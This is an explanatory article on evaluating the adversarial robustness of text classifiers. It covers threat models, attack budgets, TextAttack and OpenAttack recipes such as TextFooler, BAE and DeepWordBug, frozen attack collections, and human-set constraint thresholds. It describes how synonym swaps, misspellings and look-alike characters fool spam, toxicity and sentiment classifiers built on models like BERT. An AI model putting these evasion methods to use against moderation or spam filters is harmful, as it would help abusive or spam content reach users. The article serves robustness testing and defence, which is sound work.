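# Frameworks for testing the adversarial robustness of text classifiers

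## Text classifiers, adversarial examples and threat models

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, online platforms to pick out abusive posts for moderation, and companies to sort customer reviews into positive and negative. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled examples. The network computes a score for each category, usually scaled so that the scores add up to one, and outputs the category with the highest score as the label. A spam filter might compute 0.97 for "spam" and 0.03 for "not spam", and output "spam". Whoever runs the filter decides whether outsiders see the scores or only the label.

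Developers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy on texts held out of the training data. This measures how it handles ordinary inputs, but not texts that people reword on purpose to get a different label, as spammers have always had a reason to do. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first demonstrations of such attacks on linear spam filters to 2004. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) describes a more recent case in which extra full stops and spaces were enough to lower the toxicity scores from Perspective, Google's tool for rating comments.

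Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier keeps giving the right label when someone searches for rewordings that cause errors. Researchers have built software frameworks and benchmarks that automate this search. Their results depend heavily on which edits the attacker may make, how many edits and tries are allowed, and how close in meaning the reworded text must stay to the original.

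### What counts as an adversarial example

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) shows a sentiment classifier that labels "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with a score of 99%. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" changes the label to negative, with a score of 100%, though any reader would call both sentences positive. The second sentence is an adversarial example, an input altered so that the classifier errs even though the correct label has not changed.

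A formal version comes from Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. Let F be the classifier and x a text that F labels correctly. A goal function G checks whether an edited text x′ achieves the attacker's aim, for instance whether F(x′) differs from the correct label. Each of the constraints C₁, …, Cₙ compares x′ with x and returns true if the edit is acceptable. One constraint might cap the number of changed words, another might demand a minimum similarity in meaning. The text x′ is then an adversarial example for x if

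G(F, x′) is true, and Cᵢ(x, x′) is true for every i from 1 to n.

The formula has no term for the correct label of x′. A program cannot look up that label, so the constraints have to serve as a proxy for it. If the constraints are too loose, an attack will return texts that satisfy the formula even though the classifier's new label is correct.

This is a much bigger problem for text than for images. Pixel values are close to continuous, so an attacker can shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's error fastest, and the picture will look the same. Text is discrete, so the attacker has to swap a whole character or word, and a reader who compares the two versions can see the swap. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page from TextAttack, therefore sorts attacks by how the new text resembles the original. Some attacks aim for a text that looks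 almost the same, with a typo or two, and others for a text that means the same.

An attack on a text can easily change its meaning. Morris and colleagues give the example of changing Shakespeare's "summer's day" to a "winter's day". *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, includes an automated attack that changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic", which made "positive" the correct label. Word-level attacks are supposed to keep the overall meaning, but the review *Adversarial natural language processing* (Shaw, Ansari and Ekin, 2025) illustrates them with a swap of "excellent" for "terrible", where a classifier should change its label because the meaning has changed.

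Character edits carry less of this risk. When *HotFlip* (2017) tested its character-level examples on people, the readers' median accuracy fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%. Replacing words without changing the meaning is harder, even for people. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people who replaced words by hand fooled a sentiment classifier in about half of their attempts, but according to independent readers only 58% of those successes kept the original sentiment. The text generator in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) also tended to produce texts that scored as confidently opposite in sentiment. To discourage it from rewriting the opinion altogether, the paper tried a target score of 60% for the wrong label instead of 100%.

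The constraints have to suit the task, because a change that preserves a text's meaning can still change its correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore" when the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English.

### The threat model

A threat model defines an attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a robustness claim without a threat model is either impossible to falsify or trivially false. An attacker who may replace the entire text will always succeed, so testing against one is uninformative. For text classifiers, it helps to specify the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted edits and budget.

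The attacker's goal is untargeted if any wrong label will do and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. The two goals are equivalent when there are only two categories, but with ten news topics a targeted attack is harder. The direction of the error can also matter. A spammer wants spam to pass as ordinary mail and gains little from having ordinary mail marked as spam, so a test that averages over both directions may misstate the risk to a spam filter.

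Attackers differ in how much they know about the classifier. A white-box attacker has the model, including its parameters, and can calculate which changes would degrade its predictions most. A black-box attacker can only send queries, each a request for one prediction. In a score-based attack, the classifier returns its scores, while in a decision-based (or hard-label) attack it returns only the label. Access to scores makes a large difference in practice. For example, if one synonym lowers the spam score from 0.97 to 0.81, an attacker who sees scores knows that the swap helped and can build on it, but one who sees only labels gets "spam" both times. *LBA* (2026) formally states the label-only problem as finding the x′ of highest quality, meaning fluent and close to x, such that f(x′) ≠ f(x) and the number of queries stays within a budget η.

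NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical, since they need only the interface that ordinary users have, and white-box attacks as the way to test against the worst case. Carlini and colleagues lean towards testers assuming the worst case. In their view, a defence should never rely on the attacker not knowing how it works, and robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against a black-box one, but not the reverse.

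A threat model may permit edits to characters, words or sentences. Character attacks insert, delete or swap letters, and a spell-checker can undo many of these changes. Word attacks mostly replace words with synonyms. Sentence attacks paraphrase, as when "The cat sat on the mat" becomes "The mat was where the cat sat", or add a new sentence that doesn't change the correct label. Some attacks combine these types of edit.

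All of these attacks happen at prediction time, after the classifier has been trained. They are distinct from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data.

### What a budget does

The attack budget is the set of limits on an attack, mainly how much text it may change and how many queries or how much computation it may use.

If each word in a 10-word text has 4 acceptable substitutes, every position has 5 options, including the original word. That makes 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible texts, or 9,765,624 variants excluding the original. If an attacker can change at most 2 words, there are 10 × 4 = 40 variants with one change. There are 45 pairs of positions, so 45 × 4 × 4 = 720 variants have two changes. The total is 760 variants, fewer than one in ten thousand of those possible without the limit.

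A stricter similarity constraint also reduces the number of variants. If it halves the substitutes to 2 per word, the two-word limit allows 20 + 180 = 200 variants. Looser rules allow far more. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) lets every word in the text change at once and draws up to 8 substitutes per word from its nearest neighbours in a numerical map of word meanings. For 10 words, that permits up to 9¹⁰ − 1 variants, about 3.5 billion, and the film reviews in the paper's experiments run to hundreds of words.

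The query budget determines how much of this space an attacker can search. With 760 variants and 760 queries, the attacker can try them all. With 100 queries, at least 660 variants go untested, and the outcome depends on which ones the search picks. Some searches need far fewer queries than others. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, the human attackers needed 10.9 queries on average for a success, while some of the algorithms needed thousands.

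### The two main measures

Suppose a tester has 1,000 labelled texts and the classifier gets 920 of them right, a clean accuracy of 92%. The tester attacks only those 920, because the classifier already gets the other 80 wrong. The attack makes the classifier get 460 of the 920 wrong.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the attack finds an adversarial example, here 460 out of 920, or 50%. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the classifier still gets right after the attack has run, here the remaining 460 out of 1,000, or 46%. If the tester attacks every correctly classified text, each figure follows from the other:

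accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate) = 0.92 × 0.50 = 0.46.

TextAttack's documentation gives a real example that uses the same calculations. An LSTM, an older type of neural network, labelled 157 of 200 film reviews correctly. DeepWordBug, a character-level attack, then changed the LSTM's label on 128 of those 157, a success rate of 81.5%. The LSTM still labelled the other 29 correctly, so its accuracy under attack was 29/200, or 14.5%.

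Papers differ in which texts they count when calculating accuracy under attack. Some count every test text, while Bouri and colleagues count only those that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. One of their models, trained to sort questions from Yahoo! Answers by topic, has a clean accuracy of 63.3% and an accuracy under attack of 88.6% to 90.7%, depending on the attack. The accuracy under attack is higher because it excludes texts that the model had already misclassified. Multiplying it by the clean accuracy gives roughly 56% to 57% of all texts, which is comparable with results that count every test text.

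### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Ideally a tester would report the share of texts that the classifier gets right and for which no adversarial example exists anywhere in the permitted set. An attack cannot measure this share directly. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on that text, but a failed attack may have missed an adversarial example that exists. This is true of an unknown number of the 460 surviving texts in the example above, so true robustness under that threat model is at most 46%, and a better search could only lower that bound.

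Testing every variant of a text would show whether any of them changes the classifier's prediction. This is easy for the text with 760 variants, but testing 1,000 texts with 9.8 million variants each would take almost 10 billion queries. Random sampling is a poor substitute because it can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that occurs one time in a billion. A lower bound on robust accuracy requires certified robustness, a proof that no edit within a stated set changes the prediction. Bouri and colleagues present their 90.7% as certified accuracy, but it is an upper bound because it comes from running one particular attack.

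How far the ceiling can sit above the truth depends on the attack. In the *TextAttack* paper, Morris and colleagues ran several attacks on a single LSTM with a clean accuracy of 77.30%. Under the attack HotFlip it kept 64.57%, and under TextFooler, which swaps in synonyms, 2.23%. Somebody who had tried only HotFlip might have called this model fairly robust. (The two attacks also work under different constraints, so part of the gap comes from the rules and not from the search.)

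A small attack budget can mislead in the same way. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested a retrieval model, which scores texts for relevance to a query, before and after training meant to harden it. The training seemed to cut the attack's success rate sharply when the attack kept 8 candidate texts at a time for at most 128 steps, but the improvement looked much smaller with 16 candidates and up to 512 steps. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) used an even weaker test, which applied a handful of predefined edits to messages for an SMS spam classifier and barely changed the classifier's confidence. Because the test didn't search for edits that would fool the classifier, it is very weak evidence of what a determined spammer could do.

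Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, describe a test for whether an attack is too weak. They replace the model's last layer so that an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist within the permitted distance, then run the original attack again. If the attack cannot find one, its earlier failures are not evidence that the original model is robust. The evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test. Those defences were for image models, but the same reasoning applies to text, although distance is harder to define there.

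The upper bound also assumes that every success is genuine, which is a much safer assumption for images than for text. If only 58% of the 460 flipped texts kept their correct label, the rate among the human attackers mentioned earlier, then about 267 of the successes are genuine and the classifier was right to change its answer on the rest. The upper bound on robustness would then be about 65%, not 46%.

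## TextAttack: building an attack from four parts

An attack's success rate depends on both its rules and its search method, and before 2020 it was hard to separate their effects. Researchers kept each attack in its own code repository and tested it on their own choice of texts and classifiers. To compare a new attack with an old one, they often had to reimplement the old one from a paper that left out small details. Morris and colleagues built TextAttack, an open-source Python library, to bring these attacks into one system.

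TextAttack splits every attack into four parts. The goal function and the constraints play the same roles as G and C₁, …, Cₙ in the earlier definition. A transformation generates edited texts, such as every version of a sentence with one word replaced by a synonym. A search method selects which of them to try on the classifier.

### How the parts work together

A run starts with a query on the original text, which gives the goal function a score to improve on. The search method then runs a loop, which TextAttack's documentation describes in terms of the functions that the parts call:

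1. The search method passes the current text to a function named get_transformations.
2. The transformation returns a list of edited texts. For "Perfect performance by the actor", the list might contain one text for each synonym of "perfect".
3. The function get_transformations drops any text that fails a constraint.
4. The search method passes the remaining texts to the goal function, which queries the classifier, scores each text and checks for a success.
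5. If no text has succeeded, the search method chooses where to continue from and repeats the loop. It stops when it finds an adversarial example or runs out of options.

The goal function's score guides the search. In an untargeted attack it rises as the classifier's score for the correct label falls.

TextAttack checks constraints before it queries the classifier, so it never sends the classifier a text that fails one. A stricter constraint can therefore lower an attack's query count as well as its success rate. Some constraints rule out positions in the text before the transformation proposes any changes. One protects stopwords (very common words such as "the"), and another stops the attack from changing the same word twice.

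Some searches return to the same text many times, so TextAttack stores the classifier's output and the constraint results for every text it has processed. This alone made one genetic algorithm five times faster.

### A threat model in one command

A user can specify most of a threat model by choosing an attack's parts. In an example from TextAttack's documentation, a single command attacks a version of Google's language model BERT trained to classify Yelp reviews. The goal is to make the model give any wrong label. The transformation swaps words for synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The constraints cap the edit distance at 12 and the share of changed words at 75%, and they forbid changing stopwords or changing the same word twice. The search is greedy, so at each step it takes the swap that most raises the goal function's score.

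This example assumes a black-box attacker who can see the classifier's scores. Of the two limits on the amount of change, the edit distance limit is much stricter. Edit distance counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" takes 6 of these edits, so two swaps of that size use up the limit of 12. In a 100-word review, the 75% rule would allow 75 changed words, but the attack would reach the edit distance limit long before that.

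The command sets no query limit, so the attacker can send as many queries as the search requires. Its only check on meaning is WordNet itself, which lists synonyms for every sense of a word. "A fine performance" could become "a mulct performance", because "mulct" is an old word for a financial penalty. To prevent this, a user can add a part-of-speech constraint or a minimum sentence similarity. The example attacks only 8 reviews, enough to show that the command works but far too few to estimate a success rate.

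### Three published attacks, part by part

TextAttack calls a ready-made attack a recipe. Three of the best-known recipes, TextFooler, BAE and DeepWordBug, are black-box attacks.

TextFooler takes its substitutes from a numerical map of word meanings that researchers adjusted to move synonyms together and antonyms apart. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, objected that rule-based synonym swaps often look unnatural in context. Their attack hides a word and has BERT predict what could fill the gap. The predictions usually fit the sentence but may not preserve its meaning. For example, BERT could replace "delicious" with "terrible" in "the food was delicious". Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) introduced DeepWordBug in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. It misspells the words that most affect the classifier's prediction instead of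 replacing them with other words.

| Part | TextFooler | BAE | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal function | Any wrong label | Any wrong label | Any wrong label |
| Transformation | The 50 nearest words in the map of meanings | Up to 50 words that BERT predicts | Inserting, deleting, substituting or swapping letters |
| Main constraints | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | Part of speech, sentence similarity | Edit distance of at most 30 |
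| Search method | Greedy, after ranking words by deleting each in turn | Greedy, after ranking words by deleting each in turn | Greedy, after ranking words by replacing each in turn |

All three recipes also protect stopwords and forbid second changes to a word.

The search methods are nearly identical. Each starts with a word importance ranking, which measures how much the classifier's score changes when a word is removed, and then edits the most important words first. For a 20-word text, the ranking takes about 20 queries. If every word had 50 valid substitutes, the swaps would take at most another 1,000 queries, while an exhaustive search would have to cover 51²⁰ possible texts. So if one of these attacks succeeds more often than another, the difference is probably due to their edits and constraints.

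The constraints differ even where they share a name in the table. TextFooler and BAE both use the Universal Sentence Encoder, a Google model that turns a text into a vector, to compare the text before and after an edit. TextFooler's recipe requires an angular similarity, 1 − θ/π, of at least 0.841, where θ is the angle between the two vectors in radians. BAE's settings in 2020 required a cosine similarity, cos θ, of at least 0.936. TextFooler's rule therefore allows an angle of up to about 29° and BAE's up to about 21°, so BAE's is stricter.

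TextFooler's recipe also measures this similarity against the text as it stood before the latest swap rather than the original, so small shifts can add up to a large one. The recipe skips the sentence check for texts of fewer than 15 words, so only the word-level constraints apply to the five-word example "Perfect performance by the actor".

TextAttack's developers explain the value 0.841 in the recipe's source code. TextFooler's original code left out the division by π, so its threshold of 0.5 meant 1 − θ ≥ 0.5, which allows angles of up to 0.5 radians. To keep the same limit with the correct formula, the developers set the threshold to 1 − 0.5/π ≈ 0.841. Using 0.5 in the correct formula would allow angles of up to 90°. The developers also found that the TextFooler paper gives a minimum word similarity of 0.7, while the released code uses 0.5, so a reimplementation that followed the paper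 would be a noticeably weaker attack.

### Why success rates from different recipes are hard to compare

TextAttack's developers advise against comparing recipes directly, even though the library makes this easy. The recipes keep the constraints of the papers they come from, so a higher success rate could come from a better search, a better transformation or looser constraints. Morris and colleagues have since studied these causes separately, by setting constraint thresholds from human judgements and by comparing search methods under the same constraints.

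The choice of recipe can reverse a comparison between two classifiers. Morris and colleagues trained one LSTM on examples from DeepWordBug for 75 epochs, or passes through the training data, and another on examples from TextFooler for 20. The LSTM trained against DeepWordBug was more accurate than the other under attack by DeepWordBug (44.74% vs. 40.09%) but much less accurate under attack by TextFooler (13.42% vs. 29.63%).

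A benchmark from August 2026 in TextAttack's source code shows a better way to compare. The developers had added LEAP, an attack based on particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidate texts moves through the search space together. The library's older swarm recipe takes its synonyms from a different database, so if the two recipes had performed differently, either the search or the synonyms could have been the cause. The developers therefore gave the older search LEAP's transformation and constraints, and ran both against the same news classifier.

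Without a query limit, both searches succeeded on 95% of 20 texts, using more than 44,000 queries per text on average. With a limit of 2,000 queries, LEAP succeeded on 24% of 100 texts and the older search on 23%, a difference of about one text that the developers treat as weak evidence for LEAP. The query limit had a far larger effect than the choice of search, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the sample sizes differed.

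### What a tester must record to repeat a run

TextAttack had 16 recipes in 2020. In October 2026, its documentation listed 24, including 18 for English classifiers, two for models that generate text, such as translators, and three for French, Spanish and Chinese classifiers. The remaining recipe, Bad Characters, works on several kinds of model and uses invisible or look-alike characters to hide its edits. One of the English recipes, Input Reduction, deletes as many words as it can without changing the prediction, rather than looking for adversarial examples.

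A recipe can differ from the attack in the paper it cites. According to TextAttack's *Attack Recipes API*, the BAE recipe only replaces words, although BAE can also insert them. The recipe for PWWS, another synonym attack, omits the original's named-entity swaps because they require access to the whole dataset and its correct labels. A paper that reports results "against BAE" may therefore have tested only BAE's word replacements.

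Recipes also change between versions of the library. TextAttack's *Releases* page lists several changes that could alter results:

- Version 0.2.15 fixed a fault that made TextAttack report too few queries. It also fixed the BERT-based transformation, which had been trying the least likely words first, and changed the default settings of TextBugger, an attack that misspells words.
- Version 0.3.7 changed the faster genetic attack to match its paper, fixed a problem in PWWS and reduced the number of queries that greedy searches need when some words are off limits.

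Version 0.3.0 included another fix, according to a copy of the release notes kept by Safety, a service that checks Python packages for vulnerabilities. Until then, the BERT-based transformation considered only word fragments as its top candidates. BAE relies on this transformation, so "BAE from TextAttack" could refer to quite different attacks in two papers. The most recent version, 0.3.11, dates from August 2026, and Morris and colleagues still describe the library as alpha-stage.

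An attack's success rate depends as much on the classifier under attack, often called the victim model, as on the software. Morris and colleagues compared the results of their TextAttack recipes with those in the original papers. BAE's published success rate against an LSTM on IMDB film reviews was 73.2%, while the TextAttack version reached 88.8%. Both victims could accurately be described as "an LSTM trained on IMDB", but they used different word vectors, and Morris and colleagues expected theirs to be easier to fool.

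To repeat a run, another tester needs at least the following:

- The version of TextAttack, the recipe and any settings that the user changed.
- Every threshold, with the similarity measure it applies to and the text that each edit is compared with.
- The sentence encoder. TextAttack's *universal sentence encoder* code loads version 3 of the standard model by default and version 5 of a larger model on request, and the same threshold may let different texts through.
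- The victim model's checkpoint, meaning the exact file of trained parameters.
- The list of attacked texts and the random seed. DeepWordBug, for example, inserts random letters, so a different seed can produce different misspellings.
- The query limit, or the fact that there was none.

The LEAP benchmark specifies its model, dataset, seed and query limits and includes a script that reruns the comparison, which makes its success rates easier to check than most published ones.

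### OpenAttack

OpenAttack is another open-source Python library of attacks on text classifiers. It covers many of the same attacks as TextAttack and some that TextAttack lacks, such as VIPER, which replaces letters with similar-looking ones. Its design is less modular. For example, its version of BAE is a single class that contains the whole attack, including default settings and tags that indicate whether it needs the classifier's labels or scores. This makes an attack easy to run, but a user who wants to change the transformation while keeping the search has to edit the attack's code.

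The same attack name can also mean different edits in the two libraries. By default, OpenAttack's DeepWordBug replaces letters with look-alike characters, such as a Latin "o" with a Cyrillic one, while TextAttack's version makes ordinary typos. These edits need different defences, since look-alikes call for a filter that converts unusual characters back to standard ones.

*TCAB* includes results for TextBugger from both libraries. On IMDB reviews, OpenAttack's version succeeded in 79% of attempts and TextAttack's in 57%, but on the abusive posts of the Hatebase dataset the rates were 54% and 56%. OpenAttack's version made roughly three times as many attempts on IMDB, so the two versions did not attack the same set of texts. Running both on the same texts would show how much of the IMDB gap comes from the code.

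### Frozen collections of attacked texts

Most of these problems with repeating a run come from searching for new adversarial examples each time. A tester can avoid the search by using a fixed collection of texts that someone has already attacked. Every tester then uses the same texts, and testing a classifier takes one query per text instead of hundreds or thousands.

*Adversarial GLUE* (2021) is a small, carefully checked collection of this kind. It builds on five of the nine English language tasks in GLUE, a widely used benchmark. Its creators applied 14 attack methods and had people filter the results, because they considered automatic attacks too unreliable to use unchecked. By *TCAB*'s count, about 5,000 examples passed, spread over the five tasks. TensorFlow's *adv_glue* page lists only 148 examples in the public validation set for film-review sentiment. If a classifier gets about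 half of these right, the 95% margin of error on its accuracy is around 8 percentage points either way, so the set can't separate two classifiers that are a few points apart.

*TCAB*, by contrast, contains 1,504,607 successful attacks, with no human filtering. It ran 12 attack methods from TextAttack and OpenAttack against three kinds of classifier, trained on six sentiment and abuse datasets. Each method could use at most 500 queries per text. On the abuse datasets, it attacked only toxic comments, because an abuser wants those to pass as harmless.

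*TCAB* aims to help defenders identify attacks. It assumes that many attackers will download a ready-made attack instead of writing their own, in which case the edits may reveal which attack produced them. Its baseline system was 91.7% accurate at detecting whether a text had been attacked, and 66.7% accurate at naming the attack (or recognising a clean text). This work needs a lot of data, and it matters less if some attacks changed the meaning of the text.

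For measuring robustness it matters a great deal. *TCAB*'s creators asked five people to rate each of 5,581 attacked texts, and the original label still held for about 81% of the abuse examples but only about 51% of the sentiment examples. A classifier that agreed with human readers every time would therefore appear to fail on up to half of the sentiment texts. (The true figure would be lower if readers found some of those texts neutral, because a classifier with only two labels still has to pick one.)

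Frozen collections have another weakness that human checks would not fix. Their examples were found by attacking classifiers other than the one now being tested. A new classifier may handle a swap that fooled BERT but fail on a different swap in the same sentence. If the labels are right and the edits fall within the threat model, accuracy on a frozen set is still an upper bound on robustness, but usually a looser one than a live attack would give.

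Comparisons with older classifiers are also unfair because *TCAB* keeps only successful attacks. Each of its victim models scores zero on the texts that fooled it, so almost any other classifier will look more robust on those texts, even if new attacks would fool it just as often. The code that generates the collection is public, so a tester can run the same attacks against a new classifier and compare it with a victim model on equal terms.

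## Setting constraint thresholds by human judgement

*TCAB*'s human ratings showed that an attack's constraints can be too loose to preserve the correct label. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, the source of the formal definition given earlier, Morris and colleagues had readers rate the output of two synonym attacks, tightened the constraints until readers accepted the results, and counted how many attack attempts still succeeded.

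### Four kinds of constraint

Morris and colleagues sort constraints into four kinds and illustrate them with bad edits of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Each kind matters for only some attacks.

| Constraint | What it requires | An edit that violates it | A use in which it doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "a winter's day" | Telling Modern from Early Modern English, since the line stays Early Modern |
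| Grammaticality | The edit adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee" | Abusive posts, which hurt with or without errors |
| Overlap | Most of the characters stay the same | "conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day" | Paraphrase attacks, which may reword a whole sentence |
| Non-suspicion | The text looks as if nobody has altered it | "Am I gonna compare thee" | Pirated PDFs, whose readers know about the changes and don't care |

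A student who wants to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar. Non-suspicion also depends on where the text appears, because a sentence that looks normal in a young child's homework can look odd in an academic paper.

Synonym attacks are supposed to satisfy the semantics, grammaticality and non-suspicion constraints, but TextFooler often broke them. In film reviews, it changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick", and "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction".

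### Asking readers about meaning

The study's second attack was the genetic attack, which Alzantot and colleagues introduced in 2018. It keeps a population of edited texts and repeatedly combines and mutates the most promising ones. Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT and the genetic attack against an LSTM. For each combination of attack and dataset, they drew 100 successful attacks at random and collected ten ratings of each through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks.

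The raters saw both versions side by side, with the differences highlighted. They scored the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers required an average score of at least 4 ("agree").

Neither attack came close. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, roughly "not sure", and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70. TextFooler may have done better because it also checks the similarity of whole sentences, but the two attacks were run against different victim models, so the difference in their scores is weak evidence about the attacks themselves.

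Thresholds set by human judgement depend heavily on how the question is worded. Earlier studies often asked how "similar" two texts were, and people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if one changed word reverses the meaning. Raters still disagree when the question is clear. On average, only about five of the ten raters chose the most common answer for a text, so the threshold of 4 is better suited to judging an attack's average output than any single text.

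### What the grammar figures count

Morris and colleagues checked grammar with LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading program, and their paper contains several percentages that are easy to confuse:

- LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. These are shares of texts.
- The abstract gives 38% as the share of altered texts with new errors. That matches the average of TextFooler's rates on five datasets, which range from 20.1% to 61.2%.
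- The introduction says that LanguageTool detected 39% more errors in the altered texts than in the originals. This is an increase in the number of errors, so it does not tell us how many texts were affected.

TextFooler's rate was highest on Yelp and IMDB (61.2% and 52.8%) and much lower on the short Rotten Tomatoes film reviews (28.3%). Longer reviews probably give an attack more chances to make at least one mistake.

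Many of the errors were ones that people rarely make. Across 3,115 pairs of texts, LanguageTool found "a" or "an" before a plural word 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions. Wrong verb forms after "to", as in "want to knew", rose from 2 to 123.

### New thresholds and TFAdjusted

Morris and colleagues then looked for thresholds that readers would accept, starting with single words. TextFooler and the genetic attack both compare words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors in the adjusted map of meanings described earlier. TextFooler required a cosine of at least 0.5, which allows angles of up to 60°, and the genetic attack required at least 0.75, which allows up to about 41°. The researchers showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing the first with the second would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they raised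 the minimum to 0.9, or about 26°.

Some attacks cap the straight-line distance between two words instead. For vectors u and v of length 1, the two measures are related by

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ,

so a minimum cosine of 0.9 is the same rule as a maximum distance of √0.2 ≈ 0.45. A tester can therefore convert one kind of threshold into the other before comparing two attacks.

The researchers fixed the word threshold at 0.9 and generated texts at five minimum sentence similarities from 0.95 to 0.99. They collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per level and chose 0.98, where raters on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. This number is not comparable with the 0.841 in TextFooler's recipe because it comes from a different encoder, a version of BERT trained to judge sentence similarity. BERT trained for this task had a correlation of 0.865 with human ratings on a standard test,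 compared with 0.782 for the Universal Sentence Encoder.

The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, keeps TextFooler's search but applies both new thresholds and rejects any swap that adds an error LanguageTool detects. The table shows results against BERT, with TextFooler's figure first and TFAdjusted's second.

| | IMDB | Yelp | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating for preserved meaning | 3.41 → 4.06 | 3.05 → 3.94 | 3.37 → 4.18 |
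| Texts with added grammatical errors | 52.8% → 0% | 61.2% → 0% | 28.3% → 0% |
| Attack success rate | 85.0% → 13.9% | 93.2% → 5.3% | 86.6% → 10.6% |

The success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% on all three datasets, and just as far on two other datasets that test textual entailment. The ratings rose to about 4, although Yelp's stayed slightly below the threshold. The grammar figures are zero by construction, because the same program enforced the rule and measured the result.

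TFAdjusted's altered texts were also harder to spot than TextFooler's. Readers shown an even mix of original and altered film reviews classified 69.2% of them correctly when the alterations came from TextFooler and 58.8% when they came from TFAdjusted, compared with 50% for guessing. In the TextFooler mix, readers caught 57% of the altered reviews and wrongly suspected 18.6% of the originals.

The researchers removed one constraint at a time to measure how much each lowered the attack's success rate. On Rotten Tomatoes, the rate rose from 10.6% to 52.9% without the word threshold, to 28.7% without the sentence threshold, and to only 11.6% without the grammar check. On IMDB, it reached 87.1% without the word threshold, slightly above TextFooler's own rate. A sentence encoder may be a poor check on long reviews, since one bad substitution among hundreds of words hardly changes the vector for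 the whole text.

Morris and colleagues conclude that BERT and similar models are fairly robust to current synonym attacks when the swaps must preserve meaning and grammar. This is plausible, but a strict threshold also rejects some good adversarial examples. In one review, TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", and BERT's prediction changed from negative to positive. Many readers would accept that swap, yet TFAdjusted found no adversarial example for the review. TFAdjusted's 10.6% success rate therefore probably leaves out some genuine failures, while TextFooler's 86.6% includes many false ones.

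Another problem with automatic constraints is that the similarity models behind them make mistakes. A search that tries many candidates may select texts whose similarity these models overestimate. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) proposes evaluating constraints by attacking them directly. Thresholds set from human ratings reduce this risk but don't eliminate it, because raters see only a sample.

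The stricter attack, TFAdjusted, also produced fewer examples for adversarial training, with 825 from 9,595 training reviews compared with TextFooler's 7,382. Adding TextFooler's examples to the training data slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews, while adding TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. Neither set made the model significantly more robust on average over five training runs. Earlier work had reported that TextFooler's examples improved robustness, but results varied so much between runs that a single lucky run could explain the gain.

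### Two searches under the same constraints

TextFooler and the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues differ in both their search methods and their constraints, so the higher success rates reported in the TextFooler paper did not show that its search was better. To separate the two effects, Morris and colleagues ran both searches under TextFooler's constraints and then under TFAdjusted's, each time attacking BERT on 1,000 Rotten Tomatoes reviews.

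| Constraints | Search | Attack success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | TextFooler's greedy search | 91.1% | 77.0 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic search | 95.0% | 3,225.7 |
| TFAdjusted's | TextFooler's greedy search | 10.6% | 27.1 |
| TFAdjusted's | Genetic search | 12.0% | 4,431.6 |

The genetic search had a higher success rate than TextFooler's search under both sets of constraints, so TextFooler's apparent lead had come from looser constraints. Switching constraints shifted the success rate by more than 80 percentage points, while switching search methods shifted it by less than 4.

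The genetic search needed 42 times as many queries as the greedy search under the loose constraints and 164 times as many under the strict ones. An attacker limited to 100 queries per text would probably do better with the greedy search, so wider comparisons of search methods have to account for the number of queries. The genetic search's lead under the strict constraints is only about 14 texts in 1,000, which could be chance. The paper's other test of TextFooler against BERT on Rotten Tomatoes gave a success rate of 86.6%, compared with 91.1% in this one, so two runs of nominally the same attack differed by more than the two searches did.

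### Keeping the label without keeping the meaning

A text can lose some of its meaning and still deserve the same label. In a larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) measured separately whether meaning and label were preserved. They surveyed 378 adults about nine word-level attacks from TextAttack, recruiting 178 through channels such as LinkedIn and university networks and 200 through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. The texts were reviews of at most 50 words from IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp.

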